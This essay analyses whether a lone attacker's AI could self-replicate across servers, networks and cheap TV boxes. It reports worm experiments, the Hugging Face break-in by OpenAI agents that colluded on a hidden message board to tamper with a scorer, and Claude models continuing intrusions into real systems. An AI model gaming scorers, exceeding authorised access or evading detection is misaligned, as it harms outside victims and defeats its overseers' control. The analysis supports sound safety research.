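|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
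| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The 81% is the figure most likely to mislead, because the Claude and GPT models installed Alibaba's Qwen rather than copies of themselves. They run on their makers' servers, so they had no weights of their own to copy. Installing another model is still useful to an attacker, but only the open-weight models reproduced themselves, and the best of them did so in a third of the runs. The success rate rose from 6% for Opus 4 in May 2025 to 81% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single data-centre chip, did better than a model more than four times its size.

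Breaking into a server was often easier than copying the model. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of its runs, but the second agent it launched to do the copying found the model's files in only 26%. Many later failures came from slow transfers or from agents reaching their text limits. Better software for running the agents could probably reduce these failures.

The team also tested whether a copy could copy itself again. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on a second and 6% on a third. The researchers saved successful copies and started new trials from them, so they could attempt each stage many times. With one try at each stage, a worm would get through all three about once in a thousand attempts. In a separate demonstration without saved copies, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India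 in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each server had a different flaw, and nobody intervened after the initial instruction. The researchers ended the test while the last copy was still working.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified their experiment considerably. The servers had no firewall or intrusion detection, and they stored login details where real web applications seldom keep them. The agents also did not have to find a machine to attack. The researchers write that the main bottleneck on the open internet is probably finding servers that have suitable chips and that current open-weight models can break into.

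### A worm that chooses its attacks

The agents in Palisade's tests went from one assigned server to the next. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, a team centred on the University of Toronto, reported a test in which a worm had to find its own way around a whole network. They built an isolated imitation of a company's network with 33 virtual machines, including Windows and Linux servers, workstations and small connected devices. In every machine they planted at least one flaw from lists of weaknesses that attackers really use. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that runs on one data-centre chip. The researchers have not named the model, and they withheld other details that would help someone build a copy of the worm.

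A model this small loses track of long tasks and writes faulty code. The team made up for this with an elaborate harness, which splits an attack into phases, gives the model only the information relevant to the current phase, and makes it drop approaches that keep failing. The harness also contains ready-made tools for installing a new copy. Experts built the harness, so this experiment, like the AI Security Institute's tests, provides little evidence of what beginners could do.

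The team ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on a network of 33 machines. On average it correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (61.8%). The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The paper gives the share of the network exploited as 73.8% because it divides the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 flaws found, although its 61.8% for copying is a share of all 33 machines.

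Only 44% of the attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model chose the right approach but wrote an attack that didn't work. The worm made up for this by trying again, since different copies could attack the same machine in different ways. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time. But after a week, about ten machines in each run had still not been compromised, so some must have been too hard for this model however often it tried.

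Three more machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The harness supplied published information about these flaws, and the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three machines, that information included working instructions, so the model was following directions rather than discovering anything. Such a worm can still acquire new exploits after its release, whereas Morris would have had to write another worm to add one.

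The experiment tested less fully whether the worm could sustain itself. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with chips that could run the model, and copies on the other machines were supposed to send their requests to those five. To conduct several trials at once, the researchers instead ran the model for every copy on a shared pool of their own chips, which they acknowledge may have made the worm spread faster. They tested separately whether the worm could set up its model on a captured machine with a suitable chip, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. If the five machines with such chips had been as easy to break into as the rest, one attempt at each would have left the worm with two or three working models. That might be enough to keep it going, but nobody has yet observed this over a full week.

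### Cheap household devices

Household gadgets are much more common than servers with data-centre chips. Many never get a security update, while the servers usually have somebody looking after them. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported experiments at Anthropic on whether a model could persist on such gadgets (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). They concluded that small models may be months away from doing so.

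According to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the researchers first bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. They split Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion weights, across the boxes because no single box had enough memory for it. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. The AI Security Institute allowed models up to 100 million tokens for each attack on its simulated company network. Writing that many tokens at the boxes' speed would take about eight years, although much of the total is text that a model reads, which is faster than writing.

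The next step was installation. Alibaba's small model Qwen3.5-9B got another small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, running on eight of nine types of hardware. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports set-up times of 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model in the study and 71 to 150 hours for the larger. Copies also benefited from notes that earlier copies had left. Set-up succeeded 45% of the time in the first generation and between 61% and 84% in later ones.

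To test the complete cycle, the researchers used eight simulated Android devices in a sealed-off part of Google's cloud. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, could find a device, get in, install a model and repeat the process. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials, and 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* reports that it reached seven in the other. However, no TV box could hold a model as large as GLM-5.2. As Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) points out in an otherwise hostile article, GLM-5.2 stayed on a server elsewhere, and the devices received only a small Llama model. GLM-5.2 therefore installed a model that could not do the same work, rather than a copy of itself.

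Getting in required almost no hacking, because the devices had no password protection. Anthropic itself calls the result an "upper bound on real-world success". However, some cheap TV boxes ship with the same unprotected access, which the Kimwolf botnet used to infect more than two million devices, most of them such boxes.

Zhou and Freeman predict that models of 30 billion weights or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A model of that size could run on a group of boxes, so the same system could both attack and spread. Their estimate of how far a worm could spread is rough because, as they told AFP in an article carried by ETV Bharat, it is based on one type of device and one botnet.

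A worm the size of Kimwolf would have little computing power. Two million TV boxes in groups of 15 would run about 133,000 copies of the model. Anthropic puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, which corresponds to at most about 40 top data-centre chips. (At the measured 0.39 tokens a second per copy, the total would be only 52,000.) At $2 per chip an hour, an attacker could rent the same power for $80 an hour, so the saving wouldn't justify hijacking two million boxes. The boxes would be worth having only because no company could switch them all off, which the lone-attacker argument requires.

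### Whether copies outlast removal

A worm survives if it makes copies faster than people delete them. Suppose each copy makes a new one every T days on average and lasts L days on average before it is gone. It then makes L / T new copies in its lifetime. If L is greater than T, the number of copies grows, and if L is less than T, the worm dies out, however many machines it starts with. With constant rates, a worm that starts as one copy will have on average

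N = exp((1/T − 1/L) × t)

copies after t days, as long as it does not run short of targets.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double in a matter of days. If it doubles every two days and nobody removes any copies, one copy becomes more than two million after 21 doublings, or about 42 days. A two-day doubling time corresponds to a T of 2.9 days. In the table, T stays at 2.9 days and only the lifetime of a copy varies.

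| Average life of a copy (L) | Doubling time | Time from one copy to two million |
|---|---|---|
| No removals | 2.0 days | 42 days |
| 30 days | 2.2 days | 46 days |
| 10 days | 2.8 days | 59 days |
| 5 days | 4.7 days | 99 days |
| 3 days | 52 days | 3 years |
| 2 days | None, since the number halves every 4.5 days | Never |

Removing copies after a month hardly slows this worm, while removing them after three days nearly stops it. Even when conditions favour its spread, a worm that begins as a single copy has a T / L probability of dying out by chance, which is 29% when L is 10 days. An attacker could reduce that risk by releasing several copies at once.

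Palisade's tests give some idea of T. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If a failed attempt also takes about 45 minutes, an agent that succeeds 81% of the time makes a copy in just under an hour on average, and one that succeeds 6% of the time makes one in about 12 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. With that much time, the number of copies would grow even at a 6% success rate, provided that the agent always had another suitable server to attack. A shortage of targets is therefore a bigger obstacle than a low success rate. A worm would probably be detected sooner than the 10-day median, which covers intruders of all kinds, many of them far harder to notice than a program that moves 119 gigabytes to every new machine, as Qwen3.5-122B does.

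TV boxes would be much slower. At about 40 hours per attempt, the average time per successful copy, T, is 3.7 days with a 45% success rate and two days with an 84% rate. Neither figure includes the time to find and break into the next device. Splitting a model between boxes also makes it fail sooner. If each box lasts 30 days on average before its owner unplugs or replaces it, and the model stops whenever one of its 15 boxes is lost, a copy lasts only two days on average. To keep running, it would need spare boxes or quick replacements.

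All of this assumes exponential growth, in which every new copy adds to the rate of spread. But Guan and colleagues found that the number of copies of the Toronto worm rose in roughly a straight line at first and then levelled off. The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* reports that the worm took about five days to reach half the machines. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show exponential growth, since the easy targets run out within days. Gizmodo notes that Guan and colleagues expect spreading to become faster as models and chips improve.

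L is half of the condition that determines whether a worm lasts. Nobody has measured it, because nobody was trying to remove the copies in any of these experiments.

### Untested conditions and the dispute over them

The longest of these trials lasted a week. None took place on a network with working defences, and none sent a worm across the open internet to find its own targets. Palisade's four-machine chain did cross the public internet, but each agent already had its target. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that Anthropic has not shown an AI spreading by itself among real household devices.

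Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, thinks these conditions make the results look more alarming than they are. He told The Guardian, as reported in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, that the test environments were like "soft jelly" and that even a medium level of monitoring could change the outcome. He considered Palisade's experiment valuable and probably the first of its kind, but pointed out that malware has copied itself for decades. His main objection was that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be easy to notice.

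Palisade's paper had already addressed part of this. It accepts that large transfers, busy chips and network scans are detectable, but argues that companies that work with AI move large models around every day. The agents also used several transfer methods, which makes them harder to recognise. This argument is reasonable for an AI company or a university but weak for a hospital or a law firm, where a file of that size would stand out. However, a worm that needs data-centre chips will mostly end up in organisations like AI companies and universities.

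The objection about size also weakens as models shrink. Qwen3.6-27B compresses to about 14 gigabytes, and an 8-billion-weight model to about four, comparable to a film download. Anthropic's researchers concede that traffic would still reveal a worm. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, they say it is hard for a worm to both spread quickly and stay hidden.

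Size is a stronger objection for the most capable models. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a security expert named Watkins said that a system as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because of the resources it needs. Very few organisations have a server that could hold such a model. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, has warned that we are "rapidly approaching" a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. His team's results support this for small models and badly protected servers, but not yet for a system that could outwit professional defenders. A system without that ability would be much easier to remove.

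The Toronto team responds to doubts about realism by arguing that its simplifications limit how mature the prototype is, not whether the threat exists. It says a worm can now combine reasoning, copying and stolen computing power, and that this will remain true as models improve. The argument is correct but incomplete. The model the team used was already out of date, but its network also had no defences running, and these could stop a worm that would otherwise reach 20 machines from reaching any.

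Other experts find the results unsurprising. Chandrasekaran, the Illinois computer engineer, said that Anthropic's findings matched other recent work, but warned that nobody had independently verified them. The security writer Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that hackers already hijack refrigerators and other appliances, and that AI adds speed and scale to an old risk. Neither denied that such worms are possible. Freedom Bunker suspects a political purpose, and argues that Anthropic is presenting a Chinese open-weight model as a danger to build a case for restricting such models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the test to check Anthropic's claim about it.

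Zhou and Freeman expect defences to fail eventually. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, they call for hardening systems against replicators but also for preparing for a world "where they are here to stay". Some earlier worms were never fully eradicated, and the internet has kept working. A persistent swarm of slow, weak models would be a similar nuisance unless the models became much more capable.

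### An ordinary worm written with AI

AI could help a lone attacker find a powerful exploit and build it into an ordinary worm, without copying the model itself to other machines. The worm would be small, fast and able to run on almost any machine with the flaw, so the objections about large files and scarce chips would not apply. Like earlier worms, it would stop spreading as owners installed a fix, but WannaCry and NotPetya did most of their damage before that happened.

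In examining this route, Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. Such exploits are much harder to develop than the rest of a worm, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. Once they are available, worms can follow quickly, as happened after the leak of April 2017.

In a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters estimated what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit within three months. The scenario assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the expected damage from all such worms rose two- to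 fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Only 17 to 21 people answered in each round, and they disagreed widely about what moderately skilled hackers can do, so the figures are accurate only to within a factor of about ten.

The survey took place between July 2025 and January 2026, when models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. The median expert expected AI to reach the level described in the scenario in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Claude Mythos came out a few months after the survey and was far better at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They say they cannot easily rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, with no safeguards, would already reach that level.

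## Confinement, and the maker's own control of the system

A worm that somebody releases on purpose does not need to escape. A hostile AI has to break out of confinement first only if responsible people have locked it up, which is true in just some of the situations that "escape from digital confinement" can describe.

A customer can misuse a model that stays on the company's own servers, because the customer's software can pass the model's commands to machines elsewhere. Confinement protects the weights, so the company can still end the misuse by closing the customer's account.

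A malicious person who runs a private copy of a downloaded model deliberately connects it to the internet, where only the security of the machines it attacks confines it. Most of the debate on "boxing", or keeping a capable AI in a sealed computing environment, is about whether a system could get out against its operators' wishes, so it has little relevance to an operator who never tried to confine the system.

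An AI system may go further than the people running it wanted. This can happen to a careful company or to a criminal, and in 2026 it happened to two of the leading AI companies.

### Air gaps

An air gap is the strictest kind of box, in which the computer has no connection to any network. In the FAQ, Bengio accepts that air gaps may be one useful measure among several, but he doubts that they would be enough, because people still have to communicate with the system and it could influence them. Limiting it to short answers in a fixed format would leave little room for persuasion but would also make it much less useful. Companies also have an incentive to deploy their systems as widely as possible instead of isolating them. When Bengio wrote, hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT.

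A company can still isolate a model while testing it, before it has any customers, but Bengio's other two conditions matter more for a malicious individual. An air gap works only if nobody leaks or steals the code and weights and if bad actors follow the same security procedures as everyone else. The first of these fails for every open-weight model, and the second fails for anyone who wants to do harm. Bengio concludes that air gaps would need strong public policies behind them, including international ones.

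### Switching the system off

Bengio also answers the objection that people could unplug a dangerous AI. He replies that its maker may have designed it to resist, that it may resist because staying on helps with almost any goal, and that some people may have reasons to keep it running. He cites Oliver Sourbut's overview, *Can't we just unplug it?*, which lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off. The last two columns of the table apply Sourbut's list to the lone-attacker argument.

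| Property | Why it hinders switching off | A company's model | One person's private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people react | Possible | Possible once it spreads |
| Imperceptibility | People don't notice the danger in time | Possible, even with monitoring | Likely, since few outsiders know it exists |
| Robustness | The act of unplugging is difficult, for example because of backups | Likely, since customers expect a reliable service | Only if it runs in several places |
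| Dependence | Some people benefit from the system and want to keep it | Strong | Almost none |
| Defence | The system acts against people who try to stop it | Possible | Possible, especially if the maker orders it |
| Expansion | The system grows or copies itself | Against the company's wishes | Probably part of the plan |

*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about AI risk, is mainly concerned with dependence on AI. It points out that the most powerful AIs run in corporate data centres, and that companies are reluctant to switch off something that earns them money. A lone attacker's system has no paying customers who would want it kept running. While it runs on one rented server, the server's owner can shut it down immediately, provided that somebody notices what it is doing. The claim that nobody could shut it down therefore depends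 almost entirely on its ability to spread and on how slowly people remove the copies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test machines and broke into other computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, an application run by a customer of the cloud platform Modal, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

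Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that earlier accounts had assumed the attack involved one or two agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were each supposed to work alone, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

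The investigators inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning that the models write out before they act. OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents had found a way to cheat on all of the exercises, but their reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Most often, an agent joined the attack to find out how the scorer worked so that it could trick the scorer or tamper with it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack did not raise their scores.

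OpenAI puts the blame partly on its training, which had rewarded some agents for cheating, and partly on the tasks. The 898 exercises included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents seldom gave up, and some used riskier methods the longer they worked.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the incident far more serious than any earlier publicly known one. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) gives her personal view that, compared with the cheating of six months before, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". It is unclear what this percentage measures. The agents were after test scores, and Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But they coordinated on a scale that nobody had planned, and some ended their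 own runs early to gather information for the rest.

OpenAI owned the machines the agents ran on, so it could have switched them off at any time, but for days it didn't know it needed to. The agents set up the message board on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July. One of its teams had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people handling a related security problem in early July didn't realise what this meant. Sourbut calls this kind of obstacle imperceptibility. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. This is some evidence against the view that companies won't shut down their own systems, though the model was for internal research and earned no revenue.

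The incident shows that capable agents can attack outsiders when nobody has told them to. It is weaker evidence of what a lone attacker could do, because these agents ran on a frontier company's computers, using an internal model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a lot of computation per task. If each of 700 agents needed its own eight-chip server at $16 an hour, six days would cost about $1.6 million. A server can handle many agents at once, so the real cost might be far lower. At 20 agents per server it would be about $80,000, which is still a lot for one person.

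A malicious maker's agents would also have some advantages that OpenAI's agents lacked. The maker would give them a way to communicate and an internet connection, so they wouldn't have to spend days obtaining either. Some of OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and one paused until another told it to go ahead. A model without safety training might not hesitate. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Open models would do so between November 2026 and May 2027 if they followed the lag of four to ten months found for such models, or somewhat later if the internal model was ahead of those on sale.

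### Three intrusions at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the tests.

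In four of the six runs, all against the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real and continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 then used that company's credentials to get further in. It had considered whether it was on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. In the last run, an unreleased research model compromised one company's application, worked out that the target was real and stopped.

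Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models had been told to break into a target and were mostly mistaken about what it was, so the company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is convenient for Anthropic, and it fits Opus 4.7 least well, since that model continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic admits that Mythos 5 also went further than it should have. It sees a possible trend towards better behaviour in newer models, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

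Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate depends on how many of the tests really had an open connection, so it is not the chance that an AI will attack a stranger. The victims' response is more informative for the lone-attacker argument. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Models that used only basic techniques got in and stayed unnoticed for up to three months.

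### Making a model hostile

The models at OpenAI and Anthropic did harm that their makers did not want. A malicious maker also faces an alignment problem, because he has to get a model to do the harm he intends. Bengio argues in the FAQ that changing a machine's goals is routine, since reinforcement learning does little else, but that specifying exactly what one wants is very hard. A system that optimises a numerical proxy for a goal tends to raise the number in ways its maker never intended. A destructive goal probably needs less exact specification than the goal of benefiting humanity, so this problem should hinder an attacker less than a responsible developer.

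He may not have to train the model to be hostile in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that training it to do one malicious thing strengthens the malicious characters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers and found that its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or one called "AntiGPT".

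However, this kind of hostility appears in only some of a model's answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a model with 70 billion weights that gave no misaligned answers in a test before it was trained on risky financial advice. After the training, 40.7% of its answers were misaligned, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Such a model would also be more likely to mislead its maker.

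In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) ran the best test of whether the hostility forms a consistent character. They trained versions of an open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of bad advice or code, then asked each version 350 questions, ten times each. They counted a question as harmful if any of its ten answers was harmful. They also showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled.

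If every question has the same chance p of getting a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten tries is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. The last column shows the solution for p, which is the lowest share of harmful answers that could produce the reported results. The true share may be much higher, because some questions get harmful answers more often than others.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description | Lowest share of harmful answers that fits |
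|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, medical or extreme-sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 18–23% |
| Insecure code | 65% | Never | 10% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | Never | 30% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | Never | 22% |

Every model gave harmful answers at a lower rate in a single run than over ten runs, so none was consistently harmful. The models trained on code, security and legal data also identified themselves as well-behaved while giving harmful answers, so a maker couldn't rely on asking his model whether it shared his aims. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that narrow training does not produce a single, coherent malicious persona.

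Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the effect was broad but uneven. How a model processed a question before the narrow training partly predicted how harmful its answer would be afterwards. The result therefore depends on the original model as well as on the maker's training.

These experiments mostly tested answers to single questions, but an attack is a long series of actions. Work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), suggests that hostility may last longer when a model takes actions than when it answers questions. After standard safety training, a model with emergent misalignment behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. This makes accidental hostility harder to detect, but the summary gives no reason to think that such a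 model would follow one destructive plan from start to finish.

An obedient model with no safeguards would be more useful to a malicious person than a misaligned one. Emergent misalignment is mainly a risk for people who train a model on malicious code to get a better hacking tool, because they may find that they can no longer trust it.

### Holding a goal for weeks

Newer agents are much better than ChaosGPT at sticking to an order, but researchers have tested this only over periods much shorter than weeks. They usually measure goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the objective it was given. Arike and colleagues, in *Technical Report* (2025), ran agents through more than 100,000 tokens of work and found that all of them drifted to some degree. The drift seemed to come partly from agents copying patterns in their own growing record instead of following the original instruction.

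Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with orders to maximise profit, while messages from supposed stakeholders pressed it to cut emissions instead. Every agent kept to its orders for all 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations, except GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, including Qwen3-235B, the only open-weight model in the test. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant across the experiments, and people can't download it.

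Inherited drift would matter for a system that copies itself, because later copies may work from the notes of earlier ones. In Anthropic's gadget experiments, such notes helped but could also pass on a mistaken goal. Similarly, agents at OpenAI took up goals from one another. The finding may not apply everywhere, because the effect depended heavily on the setting when Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room.

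A maker can reduce drift by leaving less of the plan to the model. In the Toronto worm, which ran for a week at a time, the harness kept track of the goal and the model only had to solve one problem at a time. Spreading is a simple goal that a program can repeat indefinitely. A campaign in which the model had to decide when to act, hide from investigators and adapt to them for weeks would require much more judgement, and none of these experiments comes close to testing that.

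### When the maker loses control

If someone wants to cause as much destruction as possible, losing control of their agent should usually help their victims. An agent that drifts, contradicts itself or pursues a useless side project does less damage than its maker intended and is more likely to be detected. Similarly, Menon and colleagues argue that agents' inability to stick to a goal for long currently limits the harm they could do by deceiving people, and that this limit would disappear for agents that resist drift.

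For a maker with modest aims, the effect is the reverse. Morris did not mean his worm to paralyse the internet, and NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine, although neither worm had any intelligence. A self-spreading agent built to steal passwords or extort money may infect hospitals its maker never wanted to touch, or keep running after he orders it to stop. Thieves and extortionists far outnumber people who want to bring down civilisation, so an unintended takeover could be more likely than a planned one. Statement C in Bengio's formula, about dangerously autonomous systems, covers this possibility.

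An agent that loses track of its orders may still keep acting. In another of Menon and colleagues' experiments, agents had to pursue a temporary goal and then switch to the main one. Most newer models identified the right time to switch, but several didn't switch fully. An agent told to spread first and attack later might therefore keep spreading and never attack. At OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Bengio expects capable systems in general to behave this way, because more access and power help with almost any goal. If he is right, an attacker's system that had lost track of its original purpose could still keep taking over machines.

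## What defenders can stop and remove

How far a spreading system gets depends on who is trying to stop it. Whether it has taken over computer networks also depends on the definition, since the phrase could describe hijacking a few million TV boxes or disabling most of the internet.

### Degrees of takeover

| Degree | What an attacker needs | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Many weak devices | One flaw, or a missing password, in cheap products that sell in the millions | Often |
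| One organisation | A way in, and enough time to move through the network before anyone reacts | Often |
| A critical service, such as electricity or hospital care | Control of specialised systems, or enough traffic to block access to them | Yes, for hours or days |
| Most of the internet | Flaws in many different products at once, and faster spread than repair almost everywhere | Never |

BadBox 2.0 is the largest known botnet of hijacked TVs, with over 10 million Android devices, according to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). Criminals had the malware installed on those devices before they were sold, which takes supply-chain contacts more than hacking skill. Kimwolf, which broke into devices that people already owned, is a closer precedent for a lone attacker.

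Attackers have occasionally taken control of a critical service. In December 2015, hackers got into the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for a few hours. An attacker can also block a service from outside by having a botnet send it more traffic than it can handle. Attacks by the Kimwolf botnet reached nearly 30 terabits a second, which is only 15 megabits a second from each of two million devices, or about as much as one high-quality video stream. Weak devices can interrupt a service much better defended than they are, but they don't give the attacker control of it, and it can recover once the traffic stops.

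Morris's worm reached about a tenth of the internet in 1988, when the internet was very small. Nobody has come close to taking over most of it since. Conficker, a Windows worm released in November 2008, infected between 5 and 13 million computers, or around 1% of the billion or so PCs then in use. People who warn of an AI takeover usually mean something like the last row of the table, but much of their evidence concerns the first row.

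### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that if a malicious person could build a hostile AI, large, well-funded groups could build AI systems that specialise in taking hostile ones down. He compared these systems to a police force. Some readers of Bengio's essay similarly objected that by the time anyone can build a superhuman rogue AI, other people will have AI that is superhuman or nearly so, and the rogue AI will have to beat those systems too. Bengio's formula leaves out such future defenders because its statement D counts only existing defences.

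In the FAQ, Bengio agrees that AI could help defend against rogue AI, but thinks defenders would probably need safe, aligned systems first. He also concedes that many safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one. He worries most that somebody will find a better training method, scale it up with existing data and computing power, and get a system far ahead of all the others, including the defenders'. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he adds that having more good AIs than bad ones doesn't guarantee victory, because the attacker can choose a form of attack that is hard to defend against, such as a biological weapon developed in secret and released all at once.

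LeCun is right that defenders have more resources. Two million hijacked TV boxes have roughly the computing power of 40 data-centre chips, and a large AI company has hundreds of thousands of chips. But the police comparison leaves out that attackers break into strangers' TV boxes without asking, while in most countries a defender would need the owner's permission or a court order to break into one and clean it. The defenders' AI, however good, also doesn't protect machines that nobody runs it on.

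Bengio's first condition is too strict for some kinds of defence. Companies already use imperfectly aligned models to search for flaws, which is fairly safe because a programmer can check each reported flaw before changing anything. The condition matters much more if defenders let AI agents act alone on live networks to keep up with a fast worm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when they were supposed to be doing exercises. Companies therefore have good reason to hesitate before giving such agents control of their own systems, while an attacker doesn't need to be nearly as careful.

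A sudden jump in capability is possible, but a lone attacker would probably not have the new model first. Claude Mythos Preview was such a jump in hacking, and Anthropic and its partners had it before anyone else. Someone who relies on free downloads would get a comparable model four to ten months later, if the usual lag held. Bengio's scenario therefore applies mainly to the organisation that makes the breakthrough, or to someone who steals the model. It would apply to individuals if a developer published the weights of such a model immediately, because attackers and defenders would then get it on the same day.

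His biological example also doesn't apply well to networks, because their defenders can recover after an attack succeeds. A company can erase an infected computer and restore its files from a backup, if it has one, but people killed by a plague can't be brought back.

### Why more effort can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that growing investment by both attackers and defenders may favour attackers at first and defenders later. When defenders can cover only a few of the possible points of attack, an attacker who tries more of them finds more gaps. Once defenders can cover nearly all of them, extra attempts mostly hit points that are already covered.

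Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and attackers find each one with probability a and defenders with probability d, independently of each other. On average, attackers will find 100 × a × (1 − d) flaws that defenders miss. This number is 9 when each side finds 10% of the flaws, rises to 25 when each finds 50%, and falls to about 1 when each finds 99%.

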